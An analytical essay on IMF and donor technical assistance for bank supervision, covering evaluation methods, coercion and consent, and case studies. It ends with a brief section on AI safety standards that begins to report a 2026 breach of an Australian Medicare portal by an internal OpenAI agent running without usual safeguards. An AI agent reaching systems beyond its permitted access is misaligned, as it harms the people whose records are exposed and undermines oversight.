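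Politics can also interrupt the work. Guinea's political troubles in 2020 and 2021 partly stalled the reforms the FSSF was supporting, and the authorities showed new interest only in early 2022. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the IMF's evaluators found that large amounts of help between 2012 and 2020 had produced very little. Much of that help concerned taxes and public spending, so the finding does not contradict the IMF's praise for its recent banking project there. But worsening security may now delay that project.

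### What the statistical studies can show

Bassanetti (2021), in *When Does Capacity Development Achieve Good Outcomes?*, analyzed the IMF's ratings of 2,957 project outcomes in 152 countries, all from projects that started between 2013 and 2019. He used statistical models to estimate how the chance of a good rating varied with country conditions and project features, holding the other measured factors constant.

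Ratings tended to be higher where a resident adviser or regional centre was involved, where the country was more committed to the project, and where its economy was growing faster. They tended to be lower in fragile and small states, and in countries pursuing several reform plans at once. These patterns fit what evaluators have found in individual countries, but Bassanetti warned against reading the correlations as effects. The factors he measured explained only a limited share of the differences in ratings.

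The study cannot show whether assistance works, because every project in it received assistance. Most of the outcomes came from the IMF's fiscal department, and only 21 percent came from the department that deals with banking. A resident adviser could also improve a project's rating without improving supervision, by telling the project manager about successes that a visitor would have missed.

Bassanetti noted that less than 10 percent of the outcomes in completed projects were "not achieved", and took this as a sign that the help was effective. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office, using slightly later data, found that 45 percent were either "not achieved" or "partially achieved". Both figures can be right, because about a third or more of the outcomes were "partially achieved". A donor would probably want to know how many of these were laws that nobody had enforced.

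Other researchers have studied the last step, whether banks do better in countries that follow the Basel Core Principles. Demirgüç-Kunt, Detragiache and Tressel (2006), in *Banking on the Principles*, compared countries' compliance grades with bank financial strength ratings from the credit rating agency Moody's. They found sounder banks in countries that complied with the principles on information, which require banks to report accurate financial data regularly to supervisors and the market. The relationship held after they allowed for the general quality of each country's institutions.

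Ayadi, Casu and Quinn (2015), in *Does Basel Compliance Matter for Bank Performance?*, examined efficiency instead. They found no association between a bank's efficiency and compliance with the principles, either overall or by chapter, according to Central Banking's *IMF paper finds no link between efficiency and Basel compliance*. This is limited evidence against the principles, because they are meant to make banks safe, and an efficient bank can still make unsafe loans, such as to its owner's failing company. Neither study tested technical assistance, so even if compliance makes banks safer, donors still need to know whether their help increased compliance.

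### Why willing reformers distort the comparison

Comparing countries that received help with countries that did not introduces selection bias. A government that wants to reform is more likely to ask for help, and it would probably have improved without the help.

In a hypothetical group of 20 countries, half are willing to reform and half are reluctant. Without help, a willing country raises its grade on 10 of the Basel Core Principles over five years, and a reluctant country raises its grade on two. Assistance raises the grade on two more principles in either kind of country. The fund helps eight of the willing countries and two of the reluctant ones.

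| Type of country | Number helped | Number not helped | Grades raised with help | Grades raised without help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willing | 8 | 2 | 12 | 10 |
| Reluctant | 2 | 8 | 4 | 2 |

The ten countries that received help raise 10.4 grades on average, and the other ten raise 3.6. The difference of 6.8 makes the help look more than three times as effective as it really is, because the fund chose countries that were going to improve anyway.

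The bias can also go the other way. If the fund had helped two willing countries and eight reluctant ones, the assisted countries would have raised 5.6 grades on average and the others 8.4. The help would seem harmful even though it had added two grades in every country that received it. This could happen because the IMF gives priority to fragile states, where reform is hardest. But it also favours governments that have acted on earlier advice, so it is hard to predict which way a simple comparison would be biased.

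Comparing willing countries only with each other would give the right answer, but willingness is hard to measure. Sri Lanka might have seemed as willing as Georgia while its IMF programme lasted. Researchers can control for income, growth or the quality of institutions, but they have no data on what a finance minister privately thinks of a banking law.

### What a credible test would require

If a fund had more requests than it could meet at once, it could make a fairer comparison by drawing lots among the countries that were ready to start, helping some immediately and asking the others to wait two years. All of them would have asked for help, so willing governments should be spread fairly evenly between the two groups. Countries in a banking crisis would have to stay out of the draw, because making them wait could be dangerous.

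The small number of countries is a serious obstacle. If countries differ as much as those in the example, a study would need about 63 in each group, by a standard calculation, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of two grades. Just over 90 countries are eligible for the FSSF, and it ran follow-up projects in only 15 during its first phase. Good measurements of each country's supervision before the help would reduce the number needed, but probably not to 15.

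Running the test inside one country might be more practical. A supervisor adopting a new method for tracing loans to owners could choose at random which banks to inspect with it first. A separate team would then reread a sample of loan files from all the banks and count the loans to owners that the examiners missed. Counting missed loans would avoid treating a rise in reported loans as a failure. The test would not work well in a country with only six banks, or if examiners started using the new method everywhere as soon as they learned it.

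In either kind of test, the people who measure the results should not be the ones who gave the advice. They should look at what supervisors did to banks as well as the rules, and they should return after the adviser has left. The IMF could do much of this without drawing lots. It could pay an independent examiner to visit before a project begins and again two years after it ends, and to read the same kind of loan files each time. These visits would show whether supervision had improved and whether the improvement had lasted, but without a comparison group they could not prove that the IMF's help had caused it.

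## Telling a free choice from a pressured one

An independent examiner could find that supervision had improved in a country whose government never wanted the standard and saw no safe way to refuse it. The improvement would be worth having, but it would not show that the assistance had made adoption more voluntary. Judging that requires knowing what the government agreed to and what would have happened if it had refused.

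### Four kinds of consent

A country that follows Principle 20, the rule on loans to bank owners and other related parties, may have given up to four separate consents, often through different people.

| Consent | Who might give it | What refusal would look like |
|---|---|---|
| To be assessed | The finance minister or central bank governor | Declining an FSAP or a ROSC |
| To accept help | The head of the supervisory agency | Turning down an adviser or part of a work plan |
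| To adopt the standard | Parliament, or the central bank if it can issue the rule | Leaving the old law in place |
| To the standard's content | Officials who help to write or adapt it | Getting the text changed, or writing a different rule |

Any of these consents can exist without the others. A governor may want an outside assessment and then reject the advice, or accept an adviser and see parliament vote down the law the adviser drafted. Even a jurisdiction that must undergo FSAPs can refuse to do what the assessors recommend. A small country outside the mandatory list can legally refuse everything, but its officials may not feel able to.

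Consent to a standard's content is probably the rarest kind of consent for countries outside the club that sets it, though they regain some of it if they can adapt the standard to their own banks.

"Voluntary" here means voluntary for the government, which may not be what the public wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Applications for theories of coercion* describes the philosopher Thomas Pogge's complaint that rich countries let autocrats sign agreements on behalf of people they repress. In banking, a government can also refuse a rule the public wants, since a parliament full of bank owners' friends may freely reject a limit that most depositors would favor.

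### Offers, threats and baselines

An offer is a proposal to make someone better off if they do as asked, and a threat is a proposal to make them worse off if they do not. In his 1969 article "Coercion", the philosopher Robert Nozick called the point of comparison for "better" and "worse" the baseline. According to Kiener's *Coercion*, Nozick distinguished between a statistical baseline, which is what would normally happen, and a moral baseline, which is what morally ought to happen.

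Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats a slave every morning, whatever the slave does. One day the owner promises not to beat him the next morning if he performs a task. This is an offer compared with a normal morning, but a threat compared with how people ought to treat each other. Nozick used whichever baseline the recipient prefers, and the slave would prefer not to be beaten at all, so he is being threatened.

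Suppose a donor tells a central bank that it will pay for an adviser only if parliament limits banks' loans to their owners. By the statistical baseline, this is an offer if the donor has never worked in the country, but a threat if the donor has paid for the adviser for years and everyone expected the funding to continue.

The moral baseline depends on what rich countries owe poor ones. Pogge argues that rich countries used military and economic power, including their control of the IMF and World Bank, to impose rules that keep others poor. If so, they may owe the help as compensation, in which case even the new donor is threatening to withhold something it owes. According to the Stanford entry, though, a gap in wealth does not by itself make a relationship coercive. People who regard aid as a gift will see more proposals as offers and fewer as threats than people who agree with Pogge.

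Nozick's rule of using the recipient's preference is hard to apply to a country, because the finance minister and the owner of the largest bank may prefer different courses of events. Other philosophers have disputed his focus on threats. David Zimmerman argued that an offer can be coercive if the person making it is also preventing the recipient from getting something better, as when an employer offers a badly paid job while stopping the worker from looking elsewhere. A financial centre that shut out a small country's banks and then offered help in meeting its entry conditions would be doing something similar.

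Joel Feinberg went further and argued that an offer can coerce if the recipient's alternative is unacceptable, even if the person making the offer did nothing to cause the recipient's predicament. On this view, an IMF loan with conditions could coerce a country that had caused its own crisis. This captures how little choice the country has, but it also means that almost any rescue with conditions would count as coercion.

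Wertheimer (1983), in *Legal and Extra-Legal Voluntariness*, proposed that an agreement is involuntary only if one party was in fact compelled to agree and the other did wrong by compelling it. He gave the example of a patient who sues a doctor for $1 million. The doctor offers $200,000 and threatens a long trial if the patient refuses. The patient may feel forced to settle, but the settlement is voluntary because the doctor is entitled to defend the case. A gunman who demands money, by contrast, has no right to make his threat.

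The moral half of this test is difficult to use between countries. Judges have worked out over many cases what counts as a wrongful threat in a contract dispute, but no comparable court rules on the conditions that donors attach to aid. It is therefore better to report separately how much refusing would have harmed the country and whether anyone did wrong by making refusal so harmful, because people who disagree about the second question can still agree about the first.

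According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Wertheimer accepted that different baselines can be useful for different disputes. For judging assistance, the most useful baseline is probably what the country would have had if nothing had depended on its answer. This includes aid that was coming anyway, but not a new adviser.

### When a club makes staying out worse

This baseline still assumes that the club and its standard already exist. In *Power politics and the institutionalization of international relations*, the political scientist Lloyd Gruber (2009) argued that some states can, by forming a club, remove the existing situation from the options open to everyone else, which gives their own preferences more weight. His main example was Europe's monetary arrangements. The powerful states do not need to threaten anyone, because they can go ahead without the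 others. An outsider may then join voluntarily and still end up worse off than it was before the club existed.

Imagine a small country whose banks have always borrowed abroad. The main financial centres adopt a tougher capital rule, and foreign lenders start using it to decide which banks to trust. The small country's banks now pay more for loans, though nothing about them has changed. The officials who wrote the rule may not have considered that country.

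If the country adopts the rule, its decision would be voluntary under Wertheimer's test, because the larger countries were entitled to regulate their own banks. Nozick would probably have agreed because, as Zimmerman's *Coercive Wage Offers* points out, he set the baseline entirely by people's existing rights. But the country's agreement shows only that joining had become better than staying out, which is no evidence that the country gained from the rule.

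In *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, a review of Gruber's book *Ruling the World*, Rosecrance credited the book with new insights into why states join such institutions but disagreed with Gruber about why the institutions had become stronger and more numerous. That disagreement matters less here because the argument about a worse outside option could hold even if most clubs formed for other reasons.

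### When outsiders follow a financial centre

In *The International Politics of Harmonization*, Simmons (2001) tried to explain when regulators elsewhere copy a new rule from the dominant financial centre, mainly the United States, often acting with the United Kingdom. Like Gruber, she thought smaller countries often could not return to the old situation even if they preferred it. The American market was so large that its regulators had little reason to withdraw a rule because foreigners disliked it.

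She expected the outcome to depend on whether other countries would benefit from copying the rule and whether their refusal would harm the financial centre. She compared four kinds of rule.

| Rule | Did copying pay? | Would refusal harm the centre? | How the rule mainly spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum capital for banks | Yes | Yes | Market pressure, with advice and training |
| Controls on money laundering | Often not | Yes | Political pressure |
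| Accounting for companies that sell shares abroad | Yes | Very little | Companies' desire to list in New York |
| Sharing information about securities fraud | No | To a limited extent | Agreements between pairs of regulators |

The Basel capital rules spread fast because banks from countries without them looked risky. The governor of Australia's central bank said in 1995 that banks outside the standard might be seen as "somewhat inferior institutions". By 1994, 92 percent of the countries in a BIS survey reportedly used an approach like Basel's, though many had played no part in writing it. The IMF made some of its loans conditional on meeting the standard, but Simmons thought market pressure had mattered far more. Technical assistance could work well here because governments already had a reason to adopt the standard and mainly needed to learn how.

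Money laundering was different because a country that kept bank secrecy could attract customers whom stricter countries had driven away. The fewer such countries remained, the better the terms each could demand. Bankers in Liechtenstein regarded even mild duties to report suspicious customers as a threat to their competitiveness. Teaching officials how to detect dirty money would not have changed this incentive, and Simmons concluded that assistance was not enough. In 1989 the large economies set up the Financial Action Task Force, which publicly named countries with weak controls and urged banks to avoid them.

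The information-sharing case fitted her account least well. She had expected few agreements, but American regulators had more than 90 on record by the end of 1997. She thought she had probably underestimated the harm that foreign regulators' refusals could do. She also admitted that the size of such harm is hard to gauge in advance, so her account is better at explaining how a rule spread than at predicting whether one will.

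Limits on loans to bank owners seem to fit two rows of the table. Foreign lenders may reward a country for having these limits in law, as with capital rules, but the resistance to enforcing them is more like that in the money-laundering case.

Simmons wrote mostly about large and emerging financial markets. *Regulatory interdependence in global finance* (2020) finds similar motives in low- and lower-middle-income countries, where regulators and large banks want a good reputation with foreign investors and regulators, and politicians want foreign capital. It also stresses the influence of ideas from international policy circles. A regulator convinced by those ideas chooses more freely than one who adopts the same rule to placate investors, but their laws may be identical.

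### A simple model of adoption

Four quantities are enough to show how help and pressure combine:

- *b* is what the government gains from the standard itself, such as safer banks.
- *s* is the value of the help it receives for adopting.
- *p* is the penalty it avoids by adopting.
- *c* is what adoption costs, including the anger of bank owners.

The country adopts when *b* + *s* + *p* is at least *c*. The numbers in the next table are invented, and *c* is 10 in every case.

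| Country | *b* | *s* | *p* | Total | Total without help | Total without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 5 | 0 | 11 | 6 | 11 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 6 | 11 | 8 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 9 | 14 | 11 | 5 |

Country A adopts the standard because of the help. Its government likes the standard but cannot afford it alone, and would face no penalty for refusing. Country B needs both the help and the penalty to reach 10. Country C would adopt without any help because the penalty is so large, and the help only makes adoption easier.

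The last column can be used to test whether adoption is voluntary, by checking whether the country would still adopt if the penalty were removed and the help remained. Only country A would. For help alone to persuade the governments of B and C, it would have to be worth 8 instead of 3.

Country B is the one most likely to mislead a donor. The donor's help made a penalty effective that would otherwise have been too small to get the government to adopt the standard. But the donor could truthfully report that the government would not have adopted the standard without its help, and could easily conclude that the help had made adoption voluntary.

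Country C gains the most from the help, even though it would adopt the standard anyway. Its loss falls from 8 to 5, so it gains the full 3 that the help is worth. Country B would refuse without help and lose 6, so help that reduces its loss from adopting to 5 leaves it only 1 better off. Country A also gains only 1. C's government would surely value the help, but a donor that judges its spending by how many countries change their decisions would consider it wasted.

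The baseline can change the test's result even when the total stays the same. If the donor was already giving country A its help and now threatens to stop, the 5 counts toward *p* instead of *s*. The total is still 11, but without the penalty it falls to 6, so A no longer passes the test.

Gruber's argument applies to country A in a similar way. Suppose 4 of A's 6 points of benefit come from avoiding higher borrowing costs, which foreign lenders imposed only after the club published its standard. If A refuses, it is 4 worse off than before the club existed. If it adopts, it gets 2 in other benefits and 5 in help and pays 10, so it is 3 worse off. A adopts because that loss is smaller, even though nobody has threatened it. Counting the 4 as a benefit hides the loss, but counting it as a penalty suggests that someone intended it. An evaluator should record it separately and say what the answer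 would be either way.

### After the help ends

The model treats adoption as a single decision, but a supervisor has to pay its examiners every year. Suppose country A's cost of 10 is 2.5 to pass the law and train staff, plus 1.5 a year for five years. Its benefit of 6 is spread over the same five years at 1.2 a year, and all the help comes in the first two. The government still comes out 1 ahead over the five years.

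Once the adviser has left, however, each further year of enforcement costs 1.5 and brings in 1.2. The government does better to stop enforcing the standard after two years, which leaves it 1.9 ahead. It will probably let the inspections lapse but keep the law, since repealing it would be embarrassing. This would look like mock compliance, even though the government adopted the standard freely.

If getting started cost 5 and each year cost only 1, the total would still be 10, but the government would have a reason to carry on. Temporary help therefore works best for standards that are expensive to introduce and cheap to run. Bank supervision is a poor match because much of it consists of trained people reading files, which is a continuing expense. A donor can pay for longer, find ways to cut the running costs, or accept that the government may reconsider when the money stops.

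### When refusal costs goodwill

Some penalties are never written down. Suppose a country has *b* at 4, *s* at 3 and no stated penalty. The total is 7, so it should refuse. But its finance minister suspects that refusing would annoy a donor that also pays for roads and clinics, and puts the likely loss at 4. The total rises to 11, so the country adopts the standard, and to an outsider it looks just like country A.

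The minister may be wrong about the donor, but a mistaken fear affects the decision as much as a justified one. Generous donors may cause more of this fear than less generous ones, because a country has more to lose by offending them. The donor's goodwill may also depend on the country accepting the help rather than adopting the standard. In that case, a central bank might accept an adviser it does not want and leave the law unchanged.

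A donor is normally free to stop paying for clinics, but some philosophers would still object if it did so because a country refused to adopt a banking law. Kiener compares such cases to blackmail, where someone threatens to do something permissible in itself, such as reporting a crime, but improperly ties it to a demand. A donor could reduce the problem by promising in writing that refusal will not affect its other aid. The promise would be more convincing if a country had already refused and kept its clinic funding.

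Evaluators can't measure *b* or a minister's fears exactly, but they can look for evidence of both. They can check whether the government asked for help before anyone mentioned a penalty, and what happened to similar countries that refused. They can ask former officials, who may speak more freely, whether they considered refusing. They can also check whether enforcement continued after both the help and the penalty had ended. If it did, the government probably wanted the standard for its own reasons by then, even if it had adopted it reluctantly.

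### Whether any country chooses freely

The test is whether pressure changed a government's decision, so a country can choose freely while under pressure. A penalty of 0.5 would make no difference to country A, which would adopt anyway, while countries B and C adopt only because of theirs. A sceptic might object that every government acts under pressure from markets, neighbours and lenders, so no international agreement is voluntary and the test is pointless. No country will ever have a *p* of exactly zero, but Wertheimer's injured patient was also under pressure, and we can still tell the settlement from a robbery.

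How much pressure is too much also depends on the purpose of the judgment. Kiener reports that many philosophers doubt there is a single standard of coercion for every purpose. A threat to break a window may be wrong, but it would not excuse the owner for killing someone to prevent it. Likewise, a banking law passed under mild pressure from a donor might be legitimate but not count as evidence that the country wanted it.

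The sceptic is right that whether countries adopt a standard voluntarily does not settle whether it should spread. Wertheimer himself thought that plea bargains might be voluntary and still be bad policy, and that coercing people is not always wrong. If a country's bank secrecy helps criminals elsewhere, other countries may be justified in penalising it. They can defend the penalty by pointing to the harm, without claiming that the country wanted the rule. Sending an adviser to help the country comply is not evidence that it wanted the rule.

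## How free assisted countries were to refuse

Many countries that received IMF advice on bank supervision were also borrowing from the IMF. More than half of the 26 diagnostic reviews in the FSSF's first phase took place in countries that already had an IMF loan programme or entered one within three years, according to the IMF. In those countries the IMF diagnosed the weaknesses, supplied experts and set the loan terms, so a government that wanted to refuse any one of these had to consider how refusing might affect the other two.

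The figure combines countries in two situations. A government that is already borrowing may agree to a review because it does not want to annoy its lender. One that borrows two years after its review may have felt no such pressure when it agreed, but the IMF can then use the review's recommendations as loan conditions. The IMF did not say how many countries were in each group. The overlap also doesn't show that loans led countries to ask for reviews, because the fund serves poor and fragile states, many of which borrow from the IMF with or without a review.

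### From recommendation to loan condition

In at least four countries, the IMF and the government wrote reforms from a review into a loan programme.

| Country | Place of the reforms in the loan programme | Help that followed the review |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic Republic of the Congo | Better supervision was a structural benchmark, and the policy memorandum included the review's recommendations | Resident adviser on system-wide risk, and a regional adviser on bank supervision |
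| Sierra Leone | Better supervision was a structural benchmark | Resident adviser on bank supervision |
| Cabo Verde | The policy memorandum included the review's recommendations | Short missions, and supervision advice from a regional centre |
| Nepal | The policy memorandum included the review's recommendations | Training for supervisors, with other work delayed |

A structural benchmark is a reform that the government agrees to complete, usually by a set date. The IMF's Board considers missed benchmarks when deciding whether to release the next instalment, but missing one does not automatically stop the loan. In the policy memorandum, the government states what it intends to do during the programme. IMF staff negotiate its contents, but not every promise in it is a condition of the loan. Nepal and Cabo Verde therefore seem to have made a weaker commitment than the Congo and Sierra Leone.

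The IMF regards the combination of loans and technical assistance as cooperation. In its account, the assistance helped governments reach the "mutual objectives" of their loan programmes, and the programmes supported the reforms. This is easy to believe in the Congo's case. The central bank had no explicit mandate to protect the financial system as a whole, its banking rules and inspections were out of date, and heavy use of dollars made a crisis more dangerous. A competent governor would have wanted to fix these problems without a lender's encouragement.

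The same facts can also be read less favourably, as showing that the help became part of the condition. Once better supervision was a benchmark, the Congo needed expert help to keep its loan on track, and refusing it would have looked like going back on the programme. In Madagascar, the IMF's African Department considered better statistics particularly important because it needed them to monitor the country's loan. The help therefore partly benefited the lender, though Malagasy officials may well have wanted the statistics too.

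Both readings can be true of the same country, because a government includes people who want different things. Suppose a central bank governor wants to limit how much banks lend to their owners but expects parliament to refuse. The governor may be glad to see the limit in an IMF loan programme, and may even have suggested it. Members of parliament who owe their seats to a bank owner's money will feel that the IMF forced it on them.

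The IMF says the fund's project in Sierra Leone has ended. As part of the project, the central bank issued guidelines on how banks should govern themselves, manage the risk of bad loans and lend in foreign currency. If it still enforces them once it has neither an adviser nor a loan programme, that will be better evidence that it wanted them than the fact that it issued them. If it stops, the reason could be a shortage of staff rather than unwillingness.

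### Reform without a loan programme

Uzbekistan, unlike the Congo, had no reform programme with the IMF when BDO evaluated the Almaty centre. Its follow-up project went much as planned although no loan instalment depended on it, and the IMF called the implementation of both countries' projects "excellent". Two countries are limited evidence, but they suggest that a government can cooperate closely with the IMF's experts even when no loan condition requires it.

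Uzbekistan had its own reason to cooperate, because it hoped to attract private investors, who would presumably want to know that someone was watching for financial trouble. The reforms were also fairly painless, since few powerful people lose anything when a central bank publishes a financial stability report. The Congolese project, by contrast, included the rules on loans to bank owners. So the Uzbek case doesn't show whether a government under no pressure would accept help with a reform that hurts its richest citizens.

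A large loan does not prove that a government was unwilling. From 2013, Jamaica reduced its public debt under a three-year IMF programme while also receiving three World Bank budget loans. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group found that the government remained committed to reform, partly because a monitoring committee had built broad agreement on it. Ukraine also received large loans after its crisis of 2014, and about half of its 180 banks were declared insolvent in the clean-up that followed. But the government's commitment faded, and parliament delayed important banking laws. Both countries borrowed heavily, so lending cannot by itself explain the different outcomes.

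### Pressure from investors and foreign banks

A government that owes the IMF nothing may still feel it has to adopt a banking standard. In January 2016, three days after other countries lifted economic sanctions on Iran, the governor of its central bank announced that he would quickly adopt the latest international rules. Foreign companies were looking for opportunities in Iran, but its banks had a poor reputation, and the governor hoped the rules would reassure the companies.

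*The Political Economy of Bank Regulation in Developing Countries* (Jones, 2020) examines why governments adopt Basel II and Basel III when their own banks are small and mostly lend at home. The Basel Committee designed these standards for large international banks. The book, which Jones wrote with 13 co-authors, has 11 case studies from Africa, Asia and Latin America. The researchers interviewed more than 200 people, including regulators, bankers and politicians, and promised them anonymity because the subject was politically sensitive. Officials are more likely to admit that they adopted a rule for the sake of appearances when they speak anonymously than when they are thanking a donor.

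*Regulatory interdependence in global finance* found that reputation abroad mattered a great deal. Foreign banks, which by 2007 had more than half of the market in 63 developing countries, add to the pressure. Decisions by regulators in the big financial centres therefore affect countries that had no part in them. Changes in regulation and enforcement in those centres have contributed to a decline in correspondent banking, in which a bank makes international payments on behalf of a bank in another country. The Caribbean, Africa and the Pacific are among the regions affected. A small country whose banks could lose these services has a strong reason to look well regulated, even if nobody has threatened it.

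The case studies differ in who wanted the standards. In Pakistan, politicians, regulators and banks all argued for the Basel standards, while in Ghana reformist politicians drove their adoption. Bolivia's government wanted the international standards but also wanted the state to steer economic development, and these aims conflicted.

In the West African Economic and Monetary Union, a group of eight countries that includes Benin, Senegal and Côte d'Ivoire, central bankers drove adoption under pressure from the IMF. This mixture of motives is similar to the one in the example of the governor and parliament. National politicians were also far removed from the decision. When the World Bank wanted to discuss Benin's financial sector, it had to deal with the regional monetary authority.

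Technical assistance makes the standard cheaper to adopt, but it does not reduce pressure from investors. A country that does not adopt it still looks just as risky to foreign lenders. It could look worse, since a government that has turned down free experts can no longer say that it lacked the means.

### Consent to be assessed

Governments have refused assessments, including some whose financial systems mattered to other countries. When the IMF's evaluation office studied the FSAP in 2006, about 20 to 25 percent of the countries that were important to global finance or had vulnerable financial systems had not been assessed. The evaluators explained that these countries had not volunteered. Others had agreed to a first assessment but were reluctant to have it updated.

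The IMF later took away the right to decline from the big financial centres only, so the countries that kept it were the ones that might find it hardest to use.

Many governments wanted to be assessed. IMF and World Bank staff meet regularly to discuss new requests for FSSRs and the queue of earlier ones. The IMF reported in 2003 that some countries had asked for a second assessment in the FSAP's first years, after making significant reforms. They presumably hoped a better report would help their reputation, so pressure from investors may also have prompted some of these requests.

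Agreeing to an FSSR can commit a government to more scrutiny than it expected. The Gambia's 2019 FSSR supplied the main financial recommendations for the IMF's regular review of its economy in 2021. Nearly all IMF staff reports on countries that had undergone an FSSR mentioned it. A finance minister who agrees to a confidential conversation about the central bank's weaknesses may then have to answer questions about them for years.

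Countries mostly consented to assessment freely. The clearest exceptions are the financial centres that can no longer refuse. It is less clear how free countries were if they were borrowing from the IMF or about to do so, because refusing a review would have been awkward at the start of loan negotiations.

### Consent to accept help

The IMF does not explain why Bangladesh and Nicaragua had no follow-up project approved after their reviews. Either government may have declined. The IMF may also have decided against a project, since it considers how much help an agency can use and what other organisations are already doing there, or the donors, who then have to approve the project, may have refused.

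The source of funding for Bangladesh's review does not explain why the country had no follow-up project. The FSSF did not pay for that review, but it did not pay for the reviews in Moldova, Nepal, Tajikistan or Vietnam either, and those countries all had follow-up projects approved. A lack of dealings with the IMF does not explain it either, since Bangladesh had three IMF loan arrangements under way by 2023, as the title of a staff report shows (IMF 2023). An IMF loan therefore did not automatically bring a project of this kind.

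Some years earlier, the authorities in Bangladesh accepted a great deal of World Bank technical assistance for the financial sector, but they cancelled a major operation to improve the governance of banks after the World Bank's Board had approved it. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group described vested interests in the country's financial sector as strong. The government was willing to take advice but not to carry out a reform that might have changed who controlled the banks. This makes a blanket refusal of the IMF's experts seem less likely, though it doesn't rule one out.

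Other governments accepted help but limited it. Nepal had put the review's recommendations in its policy memorandum, but its officials were too busy for much of the help the IMF planned in 2024. *IMF Reaches Staff-Level Agreement with Nepal Under ECF, Flags Financial Sector Risks* (Jayaraman, 2026) reports that Nepal and IMF staff reached a new agreement in February 2026, although the IMF was worried about the country's financial sector. The delay evidently did not end the loan programme, at least when the authorities said they still wanted the reforms.

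Eritrea limited its commitment in another way. With the fund's support, it began to compile indicators of its banks' health and send them to the IMF, but it asked the IMF not to publish them. The IMF agreed, so Eritrean officials had the figures without foreign investors seeing them.

Governments probably gave this consent more freely than the other three. They could delay the work, narrow it or keep the results private, and none in the cases above seems to have suffered much for doing so. The IMF says all the recipients wanted more help, but this is weak evidence because the help was free of charge.

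Requests for assistance are more convincing when they are specific, because the official making them has probably thought about what the help is for. The governor of Kosovo's central bank thanked the IMF warmly in its report to donors, which is expected in that setting. But he also named subjects on which the bank needed more support, including the regulation of crypto assets, emergency lending and economic modelling.

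### Consent to adopt the standard

More people have a stake in whether a country refuses a standard than in whether it refuses an adviser. Jones and her co-authors identified three main sources of resistance to the standard. Politicians feared losing control over the financial system and the power to direct credit to favoured industries. Regulators doubted that rules written for complex financial systems were practical or desirable in their own. Small domestic banks also objected.

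These people sometimes won. Some regulators kept to rules based on the Basel Committee's much simpler standards of the 1980s and ignored Basel II and III. Angola adopted standards that it did not really apply, which the book treats as mock compliance. This is also a kind of refusal, though a government would hardly choose it if it felt able to say no openly.

Parliaments could also refuse during a rescue, as Ukraine's did. It had more reason than most to please the country's lenders, yet some of the laws still stalled. This shows that Ukraine could refuse, but not that its depositors wanted it to.

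The World Bank's evaluators found that, outside a full-blown crisis, the Bank was less able to persuade governments to take on the long-term work of tightening regulation and building stronger institutions. This means governments could resist in ordinary times, but also that lenders had most success when countries were desperate for money and so least free to refuse. A standard adopted in a crisis may not last once the country no longer needs the money.

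The Congo and Sierra Leone agreed to improve supervision when a loan partly depended on it. Their consent was therefore constrained, but the evidence so far is not enough to tell whether they would have agreed without that condition. Both may resemble country A in the model, which would have adopted the standard with the help alone. If the Congo's central bank was as eager as the IMF says, it quite likely would have done so, though this is less certain for the rest of the government.

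Uzbekistan more plausibly chose freely when it adopted the less painful reforms. The 26 countries as a group were probably less free to refuse the standards than to refuse the help. The assistance made it easier to comply but not to refuse. A promise to protect a country's other aid might have made refusing easier.

### Consent to the standard's content

Poor countries had very little say in what Basel II and III contain. Of the world's 84 low- and lower-middle-income countries, only India and Indonesia have seats on the Basel Committee. Developed countries dominate the consultative group through which the Committee talks to non-members. Even the emerging economies that gained seats after the financial crisis of 2007–08 take less part in the work than richer members, who have more staff and expertise. The Core Principles, which cover loans to bank owners, had somewhat wider input.

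A country can regain some control by choosing which parts of a standard to adopt. Regulators in developing countries are typically selective, according to the University of Oxford's *Basel standards and developing countries*. Basel II offers two ways to work out how much capital a bank needs. Under the standard approaches, the regulator sets the risk weights, which determine how much capital a bank must hold against each type of loan. Under the advanced approaches, the bank estimates its own risks with its own models, and the regulator has to judge whether the models are sound.

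Regulators outside the Committee have mostly preferred the standard approaches. This is sensible, because a bank has an interest in a model that lets it hold less capital, and a supervisor with a handful of examiners could easily miss the model's flaws. The standard approaches may therefore be safer for poorer countries as well as cheaper.

The argument for copying a standard whole is that writing rules takes a lot of work, and a small agency can save its scarce staff by using what others have already tried. Jones answers that a rule that worked in one financial system may not work in another, and that the gap between the international standard and the ideal national rule is widest in low-income countries. Both points are right, and together they favour borrowing a text and cutting it down. But someone in the agency has to understand the rule well enough to know what can safely be removed,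 and an outside expert could make the choice freer by helping with this.

There is some evidence that experts helped countries simplify the standards, since the Congo's central bank simplified parts of Basel III while a regional adviser was helping it. The IMF also helped Kosovo and Zimbabwe move to Basel's liquidity standards, and Guinea to revise its capital rules in line with Basel II and III. The IMF doesn't mention any simplification in these three countries, but there may have been some. It lists closer alignment with Basel among the fund's key achievements, and might not report a simpler rule as one.

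Governments can also choose to adapt a standard by making it stricter. Mozambique's central bank raised the minimum ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets from 8 percent, the Basel minimum, to 12 percent. The increase followed two World Bank loans in support of financial reform, so the decision may not have been entirely the central bank's own.

The IMF reported no decision to leave out a standard among the achievements of the FSSF's first phase. The help seems to have let countries use simpler rules as they moved towards the Basel standards, but there is no sign that it helped any country to adopt only some of those standards or to choose different ones. A regulator who wanted, for good reasons, to keep the rules of the 1980s would probably have had to make the case alone.

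Assisted countries had almost no part in writing Basel II and III. They were free to choose which parts to adopt, but regulators who already understood the rules were best able to use that freedom. The fund could have helped other regulators choose at little cost, since two weeks of an expert's time costs the same whether the expert helps a country with six banks adopt all of Basel III or work out which parts it doesn't need.

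## What help governments can get now to meet AI safety standards

Only a few countries are home to a frontier AI developer, a company that builds the most capable AI models. Governments elsewhere have little power over how these companies train their models. For them, adopting an AI safety standard would mostly mean doing four other jobs:

- They would test AI systems before the public uses them, in the languages people speak and against users who try to misuse them.
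- They would secure government networks against AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own.
- They would receive reports of incidents, judge how serious each one is and pass it to people who can act.
- They would question foreign providers about what their systems did.

A bank supervisor can send examiners into a bank to read its files. But the records of what an AI agent did usually belong to a company in another country, so the fourth job depends heavily on that company's cooperation.

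### The Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes what followed, drawing on emails and text messages that a minister later gave to parliament.

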